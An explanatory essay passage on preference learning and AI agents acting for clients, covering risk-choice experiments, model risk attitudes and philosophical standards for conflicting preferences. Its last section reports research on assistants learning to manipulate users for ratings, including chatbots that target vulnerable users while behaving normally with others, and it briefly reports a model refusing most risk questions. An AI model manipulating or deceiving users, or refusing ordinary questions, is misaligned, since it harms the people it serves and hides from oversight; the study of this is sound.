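To learn why answers differ, a developer has to record or control what influences them. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse the prompt and the two responses like a treatment in a medical trial, with the annotator's choice as the outcome. They show that reward differences between responses are identifiable under the Bradley-Terry model if three conditions hold: the recorded choice is the one the person would make for that pair, no unrecorded factor affects both which texts people see and what they choose, and every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

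The second condition fails when people write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and prefer more detailed responses. Suppose experts write 90% of the technical questions and choose the detailed response 80% of the time, while laypeople choose it 30% of the time. Detailed responses then win 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of comparisons on technical questions. A reward model would learn to favour detailed responses to technical questions, even from laypeople, who usually prefer less detail. Recording expertise, or assigning the questions at random and modelling the two groups separately, would avoid the mistake.

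The third condition can't hold literally, because nobody can show annotators every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as tone and accuracy, captures everything that affects the reward, and that every combination of those features occurs in the data. If questions about work always receive formal responses, even unlimited data won't show whether people would prefer informal ones.

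A developer can apply the same approach to the two wordings by assigning them at random and recording which one each annotator saw. This recovers both gaps, 1.39 in favour of A and 0.85 in favour of B, and shows that the wording caused the difference. The developer still learns only how people would answer under each wording, and if earlier questions also influence the answers, the developer has to randomise and record those too. A reward model has a stable ranking to learn for pairs where the same response wins under every reasonable wording, but the choice between A and B changes with the wording.

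## How well do AI agents reproduce a person's choices under risk?

A developer can avoid the problems of pooled judgements by giving an AI agent information about only the person it acts for, either a record of their choices (which economists call revealed preferences) or their own description of what they want (stated preferences). A record of choices doesn't show why the person made them, and descriptions are incomplete. For example, a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a very long layover because they didn't think to rule that out.

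### Showing and telling

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two kinds of information. In the experiment, 267 people each made 13 choices between gambles, mostly for a few dollars. With those choices still on screen, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. An agent's choices could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

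The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. One agent saw only the person's first 13 choices and another saw only the instructions. The table shows how often each agent matched the person's new choices, along with some comparisons.

| Basis of the prediction | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
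| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The first row shows that most of the agents' success did not depend on knowing the person. An April version of the paper, with 147 participants, lists the questions. In two of the 13 new ones, one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect, and in a third, the average payouts differed by $7.50. An agent that got these three right and guessed at random on the other ten would match about 62% of choices if everyone took the better option in those three. Compared with the 65% baseline, agents that knew a person's choices made about a quarter fewer errors, and agents that knew the person's instructions made about a sixth fewer.

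The expected utility model has two parameters per person, ρ for risk aversion and another for noise, and it did as well with the 13 choices as the AI agent, which used Opus 4.5. A newer AI model, or one trained on large datasets of human choices like the networks described earlier, might do somewhat better.

People's instructions seem to have guided agents less well than their choices did because the instructions left information out. Agents given instructions that an AI wrote from the same choices matched nearly as well as agents given the choices themselves, so written instructions can convey most of the information. In the April sample, agents following people's own instructions matched only 69% of the choices those people had just made and could still see, about the same as for their later choices. An agent that saw only two of a person's choices matched as many new ones as an agent that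 read the person's instructions.

### How high could the score go?

No agent can match every choice a person makes, because people don't always repeat their own choices. Ellis and Huang don't report how often their participants would have repeated theirs, but other experiments give a rough idea. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people who saw the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice gave the same answer about 71% of the time.

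An agent can beat this figure, because it can always pick the option that the person usually prefers. If someone picks their usual option with probability q, they give the same answer twice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If every question is equally hard, a repeat rate of 71% implies a q of about 0.82, so a perfectly informed agent would match 82% of choices. If people always gave the same answer to 42% of the questions and chose at random on the other 58%, they would also repeat 71% of their answers, but a perfectly informed agent would match only 71%. The ceiling for questions with this repeat rate is therefore between 71% and 82%, and 74% may already be close to it. The ceiling for Ellis and Huang's questions could be higher, because a few of them had an obviously better option.

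Some of this variation is deliberate. Five of the first-round questions came from an earlier experiment in which Agranov and Ortoleva asked people some questions several times in a row and told them about the repetition. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 71% of participants still gave different answers. Of those, 79% said they had meant to, typically to hedge or diversify, according to the working paper *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*.

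A match rate is a poor measure for people who don't always make the same choice about the same gamble. Suppose a client wants to take a certain gamble half the time. An agent that always refuses it will match about half of the client's choices, and so will one that tosses a coin, but only the second takes the gamble as often as the client wants. A better test would also compare how often the agent and the client take each gamble.

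### People who don't fit expected utility theory

Six of the 13 questions in each round tested for the kind of inconsistency that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. One set in the first round was:

- $3 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4
- $3 for sure, or a 20% chance of $4 and a 75% chance of $3
- a 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

Someone who maximises expected utility must choose the first option in all three questions or the second in all three. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, each choice depends only on whether the utility of $3 is more than 0.8 times the utility of $4. Many people instead take the sure $3 in the first question and the chance of $4 in the third, which is the common ratio effect described earlier. Taking the sure $3 in the second question and the chance of $4 in the third is the common consequence effect. Both effects also occur in reverse.

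With two sets of questions, a participant could show up to four of these effects, and 76% of the April sample showed at least one. For participants who showed none, the agent that read instructions and the agent that saw choices did equally well. Each additional effect lowered the match rate by about 4 percentage points for the agent that read instructions and about 2 points for the agent that saw choices, after adjusting for traits such as age and reasoning ability.

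If a person follows expected utility theory, an agent can use one answer in each set to predict the other two. But some people prefer certainty and still choose the riskier option when both options are unlikely to pay. An agent told to "take the safer option" for such a person would get the third question wrong. The person's past choices reveal this exception, but only for the probabilities in those choices. Ellis and Huang changed the probabilities between rounds in ways that should produce different effects, so an agent that copied a person's exceptions from the first round could make mistakes in the second.

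Noise is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would show two of the four effects on average. The count therefore identifies erratic people as well as those who consistently prefer certainty, and erratic people are hard to predict from any information. The experimenters would have to repeat the questions to tell the two groups apart.

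### Choosing which agent to trust

Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Only 56% picked the one that later did better, which is not reliably different from guessing. In the April sample, most people chose the agent they expected to be more accurate, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who relied on their instructions expected this to raise the match rate by 7 points, but the rate fell by 4. When explaining their decision, 77% mentioned the AI's ability and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate.

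The test was hard to pass, however. In April, the two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions, or about three per person. The overall match rates imply that the agent that saw choices was right in about 58% of these disagreements. At that rate, it would do better for about 62% of people whose agents disagreed three times. So even someone who knew that choices were the better source on average would often pick the agent that did worse for a particular person.

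Giving an agent both instructions and choices did not solve the problem. In the April sample, Opus 4.5 matched 75% of choices when given choices alone but 72% when given both, because it followed the instructions in two-thirds of the cases where the two conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the choices more often and did about as well with both as with choices alone. An agent that obeys explicit instructions is appealing, and these match rates do not measure whether copying people's choices serves them.

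All of these results come from new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Ellis and Huang raised the stakes tenfold in two questions, but the largest prize was still only $47. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent that has seen someone's choices over a few dollars could predict what they would do with a pension, and the earlier evidence on small bets gives reason to doubt that it could.

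### What models do when nobody tells them

When an agent knows little about its client, its own habits matter more. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured these habits by giving models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but takes the sure amount when offered 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5. This counts as risk neutral, and lower figures mean more caution.

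OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards neutrality. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. OpenAI's smaller models changed less steadily, but by GPT-5.6 they were all within half a token of neutral.

The team also asked models to choose for different recipients. In this part of the study, the tokens had no stated value.

| Model | Choosing for itself | For another AI | For a human |
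|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |

Even the most cautious of these models may take more risks than the people they would act for. Most of Ellis and Huang's April participants had a ρ between 0 and 1, and the median within that group was 0.35. If each token were worth a dollar, someone with that ρ would value the gamble at about 7 tokens. This person would rather have a sure 8 or 9 tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol would choose the gamble on their behalf.

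Mikaelson and colleagues use "stability" to mean how little a model's answer changes when nothing important about the question does. They measured sampling stability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when a model gets the same prompt repeatedly. They measured perturbation stability as the largest difference between certainty equivalents when they changed details such as the wording or the order of the options. A higher figure on either measure means a less stable model.

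By these measures, Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four leading models compared, although the paper calls it the most stable in one sentence. Its sampling figure was 0.31 tokens, while none of the other three exceeded 0.04. Showing it the sure amounts one at a time instead of together changed its certainty equivalent by up to 1.46 tokens, about 15% of the gamble's average payout. This made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

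"Consistency" refers to larger changes, such as the subject of the decision or the amount at stake. The researchers compared older and newer models from seven families in 21 situations, including choices about medicine, farming and the model's own computing power. The older Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models answered noticeably differently in 5 to 13 of these situations than when they were given only the numbers. Their successors did so in at most one, a decision about a pension fund.

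Most of the older models could already calculate average payouts, but other features of the situation more often outweighed those averages in their choices. Newer models tend to calculate the average and act on it, which would explain why they are both more stable and more risk-neutral. Stability therefore doesn't show that a model matches the client well, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

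Some models are exceptions to the trend. GLM-5.2 is more cautious than its predecessor, and Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused 69% of the time when choosing for a human, and in one scenario its refusal rate was 89% with one option listed first and 1% with the other first.

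Models that are risk-neutral about small amounts may not be risk-neutral about large ones. When the average payout of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting a guaranteed amount about 8% below the average. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from accepting about 5% below the average to accepting 15% below. A fund manager who tested a model on a small account would therefore find it more cautious with the whole portfolio.

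In the pension scenario, a model managing teachers' retirement savings chose between a certain annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The gamble's average return is 7%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 would all have accepted a certain return of less than about 5.6%. Opus 5 explained one such choice by saying that the fund owes fixed pensions and that a shortfall would harm the teachers. A model's explanation may not reveal what drove its answer, but a good adviser would raise both considerations, and a record of a client's small bets would include neither.

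All of the gambles had even odds, and most were hypothetical, so they don't show how the models treat rare disasters or manage real money.

### Agents that choose between now and later

No study seems to have tested whether agents can learn one person's patience and then choose for that person, as Ellis and Huang did for risk. The closest work from 2026, Mráz and Shenk's *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changes the patience of the model itself. Mráz and Shenk compared Qwen3-32B's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers to find a direction that separates them. Pushing the activity along this direction as the model ran made it more or less willing to wait for a larger payment. The effect was large both ways and carried over to choices about money they had not used to find the direction.

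A developer could use this method to offer assistants with different levels of patience. The method doesn't show which level suits a given client, and there is no obvious way to convert the size of the push into a discount rate. The developer would have to measure the model's choices at each setting and compare them with the client's.

The client's inconsistency would again limit how often the agent could match their choices. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found that people contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated choices between delayed rewards when the options were easiest to compare, and about four times as often when they were hardest. By the formula used above, even a perfectly informed agent would match at most about 97% of the easiest choices and 89% of the hardest. An experiment on delay should therefore repeat some questions, so that readers can tell a poor agent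 from an inconsistent client.

### Fitted agents or a menu?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to give an agent a suitable attitude to risk. A "proxy agent" learns its user's attitude and tries to act as the user would. The developer sets the attitude of an "off-the-shelf tool", and users choose from a menu of these tools after seeing how each has performed.

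They model the menu on the portfolios that investment firms offer. In one example from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The worst loss would have been 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. A saver can compare these figures without knowing anything about ρ, and the developer can leave out reckless options.

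How closely an agent should follow its user's attitude to risk depends partly on what the agent is for. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name should take risks as that person would, because other people will treat its actions as the user's own. An investment tool need not follow its user's attitude as closely if the user mainly cares about the result. Someone who hates having their savings at risk may still object to a risky strategy, though, even if it made money.

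Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubted that developers could build good proxies from choices between hypothetical lotteries. They argued that the results depend too much on the stakes, the probabilities and the context, so an agent would learn the peculiarities of the questions. They preferred observing real behaviour or asking people how willing they are to take risks in general, and suggested starting by sorting users into broad categories.

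The experiment by Ellis and Huang partly resolves this doubt. A person's choices between gambles helped an agent predict their later choices, and helped more than instructions in the person's own words. This is evidence against relying on written descriptions, though a general rating of one's willingness to take risks might work better than free-form instructions about gambles. However, the new questions had the same format as the old ones, and fitted preferences have always predicted best when the format stays the same.

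Their results also suggest that a menu would lose little. Seeing two of a person's choices raised the agents' match rate from 65% to 71%, and seeing all 13 raised it only to 74%. If everyone answers the same two questions, their answers can sort them into at most four groups, so a menu with four settings could capture two-thirds of the benefit of knowing the person's choices. Fitting an agent more closely may still be worthwhile when it makes the same kind of decision many times and can check its predictions against what the client does.

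For a pension, the newer evidence favours the menu. Savers make few such decisions for an agent to learn from, and small bets are a poor substitute. Developers can't create the menu simply by offering different models, because several leading models are almost equally close to risk-neutral in the token gamble. They would have to set each option's risk attitude and test that it holds when the wording and stakes change. They would also have to check that savers choose well from the menu. Ellis and Huang's participants were poor judges of which agent would represent them, but they chose without seeing either agent's record, which Clatterbuck and colleagues want users to have.

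## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should an AI serve?

An assistant that could predict all of a client's choices would still have to decide which ones to act on when they conflict. For example, a cautious client refuses any single coin toss to lose $100 or win $110, but would accept a package of 100 of them. Another client tells the assistant on the 1st of the month to move $200 into savings on payday, then cancels the transfer on payday and spends the money.

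### Correct the mistakes and serve what remains

An AI could work out what a person would have chosen without making any mistakes, and act on that. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how a doctor treating an unconscious patient could use the method of Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker mentioned earlier. The doctor has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about health gambles. The doctor fits prospect theory to them, keeps the utility curve, and replaces the loss weight and the decision weights with the values that expected utility theory requires.

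If the cautious client's refusals come from loss aversion, the assistant should accept every toss. For the saver, the equivalent correction is to set the present-bias parameter β to 1, so the assistant would make the transfer and ignore the cancellation.

Infante and colleagues object that this method assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology keeps the person from acting on them. Nobody has shown that such an agent exists. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly support the automatic kind. We have no reason to assume reflective thinking could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

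The critics accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity has made a mistake that can be proved from the bills. But in an experiment with coffee mugs, students who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, yet nothing shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

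Even perfect reasoning might not remove the inconsistency. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They also imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. If neither is better overall given these facts, SuperReasoner can take whichever is at the front without making an error. Similarly, the saver might understand both options perfectly and still choose differently on the two dates.

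One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, how people reason) from structural rationality (roughly, whether their preferences fit together). On the structural account, purification only makes preferences coherent, as an editor removes contradictions from a manuscript.

There is usually more than one way to make conflicting preferences consistent. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of expected utility theory, once preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate his axioms. After redescribing the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, Savage reversed the second preference, but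 reversing the first instead would also have made his preferences consistent.

Hausman offers a different defence. He holds that economists should try to remove distortions from preferences because preferences are usually good evidence of what makes a life go well, even though satisfying them isn't what makes it go well. *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach it criticises. His version still requires some independent sign of which preference is distorted, and the assistant may not have one in the saver's case.

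*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. It distinguishes approaches that require a person's welfare to be context-independent from approaches that let the person's choices determine welfare. An assistant can't do both for the saver, because the saver's choices depend on the date.

### Count only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. When choices conflict, they leave the options unranked rather than ask what the person really wants.

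Suppose the saver can put the $200 into an account that pays 5%, put it into an otherwise identical account that pays 2%, or spend it on a weekend away. On the 1st, the saver ranks the options in that order. On payday, the saver ranks the weekend first, then the 5% account, then the 2% account. The saver prefers the 5% account to the 2% account on both dates, so the assistant can rule out the 2% account. But the weekend moves from last to first, so the criterion doesn't rank it against either account.

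A ranking of this kind can place a above b and b above c without placing a above c. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, someone choosing between pairs of options takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, but takes a when all three are available. The person never chooses b when a is available, or c when b is available, so a ranks above b and b above c. But a doesn't rank above c, because the person chose c when those were the only two options. When all three are available, an assistant should pick a, because a is the only option that no other ranks above. When only a and c are available, the assistant has no basis for choosing.

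Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking has no cycles, so nobody can exploit an assistant that follows it the way an experimenter could exploit the student who reversed his preferences between bets. They also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

For long-term saving, the gaps are enormous. Suppose a client is a beta-delta discounter with β = 0.95 per day, linear utility and a δ so close to 1 that we can ignore it. If this client could commit today, they would give up $100 now for anything above $105.26, whether it arrived tomorrow or in a year. But the criterion also counts decisions that the client makes in stages, where each day can bring a new temptation to settle for 5% less. It therefore ranks waiting above spending only if

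later payment × 0.95^(days of delay) > $100

The later payment has to exceed $105.26 after one day, $466 after 30 days and about $13.5 billion after a year. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement.

They consider narrowing the gaps by excluding some choices. If they exclude decisions made in stages, the best way to spread an ordinary budget over time is the one the client prefers at the start. That would favour the saver's plan, but the exclusion needs its own justification. A stronger reason to exclude a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. That reason may not apply to the saver on payday, who may understand the options perfectly well.

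The assistant can't resolve the conflict by asking the saver in advance which choice should count. On the 1st, the saver will probably side with the plan, but they will be answering as far ahead of the reward as when they made the plan. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people trust choices made in advance because distance protects against temptation, while others think only the person in the moment appreciates what the reward is worth.

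If the cautious client refuses a single toss however the assistant describes it, the criterion supports refusing. The criterion doesn't rank taking all 100 tosses against taking none, because the client accepts them as a package but refuses them one by one.

Bernheim and Rangel advise accepting the ambiguity where the ranking has a gap, but an assistant that has to act needs a further rule. It could discard the options that lose in every situation, show the client the rest along with the client's own conflicting choices, and meanwhile do whatever is easiest to undo. For the saver, that might mean moving the $200 into an account that allows withdrawals at any time. This rule is sensible, but it comes from a judgement about caution rather than from the client's choices.

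### Protect the client's options

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, proposes in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) a standard based on people's opportunities, which can be assessed even if their preferences are inconsistent. In his view, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for, including things they don't want now. Adding an option never reduces a person's opportunity, whatever they would choose. This standard suits people who regard all their choices as their own, even when those choices contradict each other.

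An assistant that followed it would offer the cautious client both the single tosses and the package, and accept either answer. It would obey the saver on both dates. A locked account is a harder case, since it adds an option on the 1st but removes one on payday. Someone who values the freedom to change their mind will see the lock as a loss, but the saver may want the lock because it removes that option.

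People can also end up with less when they have more options. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam when the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has 30. The larger display still offers more opportunity by Sugden's standard.

Sugden's standard is most useful for deciding what to offer, but an assistant often has to act. If it can show the client only three of 10,000 funds, it can't choose them by comparing opportunities, because any three will leave out the rest. It also needs some view of what the client is likely to want.

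### Follow the standards of the role

Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role, using preferences as evidence rather than as the target. They still accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. A general assistant should instead try to be a good assistant. It should be wary of extrapolating a user's preferences from one context to another, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and look for the values behind a request.

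For the saver, this means asking what the money is for, which a record of choices doesn't show. The savings might be for a house deposit, and the weekend might be a last visit to a dying parent. Both instructions would then make sense, and the assistant could look for another way to make up the $200. For the cautious client, the assistant would ask whether losing $100 would cause hardship or merely be annoying, which a record of choices doesn't show either.

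A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) write that loyalty can mean either following the person's instructions or using discretion to serve their best interests. They favour the second for AI, because users can't give complete instructions to a system they don't fully understand.

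The prudent investor rule ties a trustee's duties to modern portfolio theory, in which investors judge each investment by what it adds to the risk and return of the whole portfolio. A trustee following the rule would give little weight to the cautious client's refusals of single tosses, because the client made them without considering the rest of their money.

Benthall and Shekman also suggest that an AI adviser could learn a client's reward function while assuming one level of patience, then give advice based on the same rewards but more patience. This would be a natural way to help the saver. But as with the two gym clients, different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the adviser would need other evidence about the client's rewards before it could safely change the level of patience.

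A standard for a role can also override someone whose values are merely unusual. Benthall and Shekman concede that legal standards may let designers ignore real differences between users, and Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. Under such standards, different roles would justify treating the same person differently. A banking app should cancel the saver's transfer when asked, whereas a pension trustee may have to refuse to release the money, a difference people already accept.

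### Are the caution and the impatience irrational?

Purification assumes that departures from expected utility theory are errors. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. To choose good means to their ends, people have to consider how much they value each outcome, how likely it is, and how far they would trade a secure minimum for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory leaves people free to set their own values but dictates how they make that trade. Buchak sees no good reason for the restriction. In her theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

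u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 25%, and someone with linear utility values the $100/$110 toss at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50. This resembles the probability weighting in prospect theory, but Buchak's person correctly judges the chance of winning to be even and cares more about what happens if they lose.

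A major objection is that people with such preferences may be unable to keep to their plans. Suppose someone with square-root utility and r(p) = p² faces Savage's first choice. With money measured in units of $100,000, the sure $500,000 has a value of √5 = 2.236 and the gamble a value of 2.219, so they plan to take the sure amount. Both options pay $500,000 on 89 of the 100 tickets. If the person learns before choosing that the ticket is one of the other 11, the gamble becomes a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. Its value is then 4.13, so they abandon the plan and gamble.

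If they foresee this, they will pay a small amount to avoid learning anything about the ticket. Buchak accepts that avoiding free information can be rational, while critics see it as a sign that the theory is wrong. Tan and colleagues side with those who think rational agents need not follow expected utility theory.

Even if Buchak is right, a client who takes their other financial risks into account should accept the toss. Her theory still implies that people prefer better chances of more money, so the earlier result about background risk applies. Her argument therefore gives the assistant a reason to respect a client's wish for a cautious pension, but a much weaker reason to respect their refusal of small bets they consider in isolation.

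The debate about time preferences is older. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick argued that the date of an experience is not in itself a reason to care about it less. On his view, people can reasonably discount a later reward because they might die first, but not simply because it is later. Many economists instead treat a constant discount rate as a taste that isn't open to rational criticism.

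In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that overlapping memories, intentions and character connect people to their future selves, and that this connection weakens over the years. It may then be rational to care less about a distant future self. But Parfit thought that great imprudence might also be morally wrong, because it resembles harming someone else. An assistant that accepted this would have a reason to protect its client's older self, even from a consistent decision not to save.

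Parfit's argument could justify saving only modestly for old age, but it doesn't explain present bias. A β of 0.75 reduces the weight of everything after today by a quarter, and nobody's memories and character change that much overnight. If the saver's cancellation is reasonable, it is more likely because of something they learned or needed on payday.

### When the assistant also chooses the question

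An assistant can influence the choices it observes, because it decides when to ask its client and how to describe the options. If the client already has a preference, a slanted question produces a wrong answer, and the client may later complain. But if the client forms a preference while answering, the slanted question can produce a preference that the client sincerely holds. The client is then pleased when the assistant satisfies it, so the feedback doesn't show that anything went wrong.

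Training can reward this without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train an assistant to earn good ratings, and that 80% of clients who decide to save are satisfied a month later, compared with 95% of those who decide to spend. If the assistant describes saving as income in retirement, 70% of clients choose to save. If it describes saving as a cut in take-home pay, 40% do. The share of satisfied clients is

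retirement income: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 95% = 84.5%

cut in pay: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 95% = 89%

Training will favour the second description. Both descriptions are accurate, and every client gets what they asked for, but the assistant has learned to discourage saving because spenders are easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues study this incentive with a model in which an assistant's actions can change a person's reward function. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 by Bob's current standards, but it makes him a believer who rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

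They compare eight objectives a developer might choose instead and find a flaw in each. The table applies four of them to the saver.

| What the assistant tries to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It turns the client into a contented spender |
| The client's verdict at the end | Any persuasion is acceptable if the client ends up approving |
| What the client wanted at the start | It holds the client to the plan even after a good reason to change it |
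| Only results that every possible version of the client prefers to having no assistant | It often has to do nothing |

An assistant that follows someone's initial wishes can still change those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

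The last objective in the table resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, since both rely on agreement. But Carroll and colleagues also count preferences the client could develop, including ones the assistant could cause. This protects the client from manipulation but leaves even fewer permitted actions. Their objective also treats having no assistant as a neutral baseline, although a saver without one still faces an employer's default contribution and a bank's advertising.

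Making the assistant plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that considers only the next step can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

Later experiments suggest that this risk arises in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily hide the problem. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but training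 on real users' feedback creates the same incentive to manipulate them.

Developers can reduce the incentive by taking the wording of important questions out of the assistant's control. They could write several fair descriptions of a savings decision and use the random assignment described earlier to test whether the wording changes clients' answers. If it does, the assistant could show the client all the descriptions and ask again after a few days. This procedure may still influence the answer, but the assistant can't adjust it to get the answers that earn the best ratings, and the client can consider the decision from more than one side before making it.
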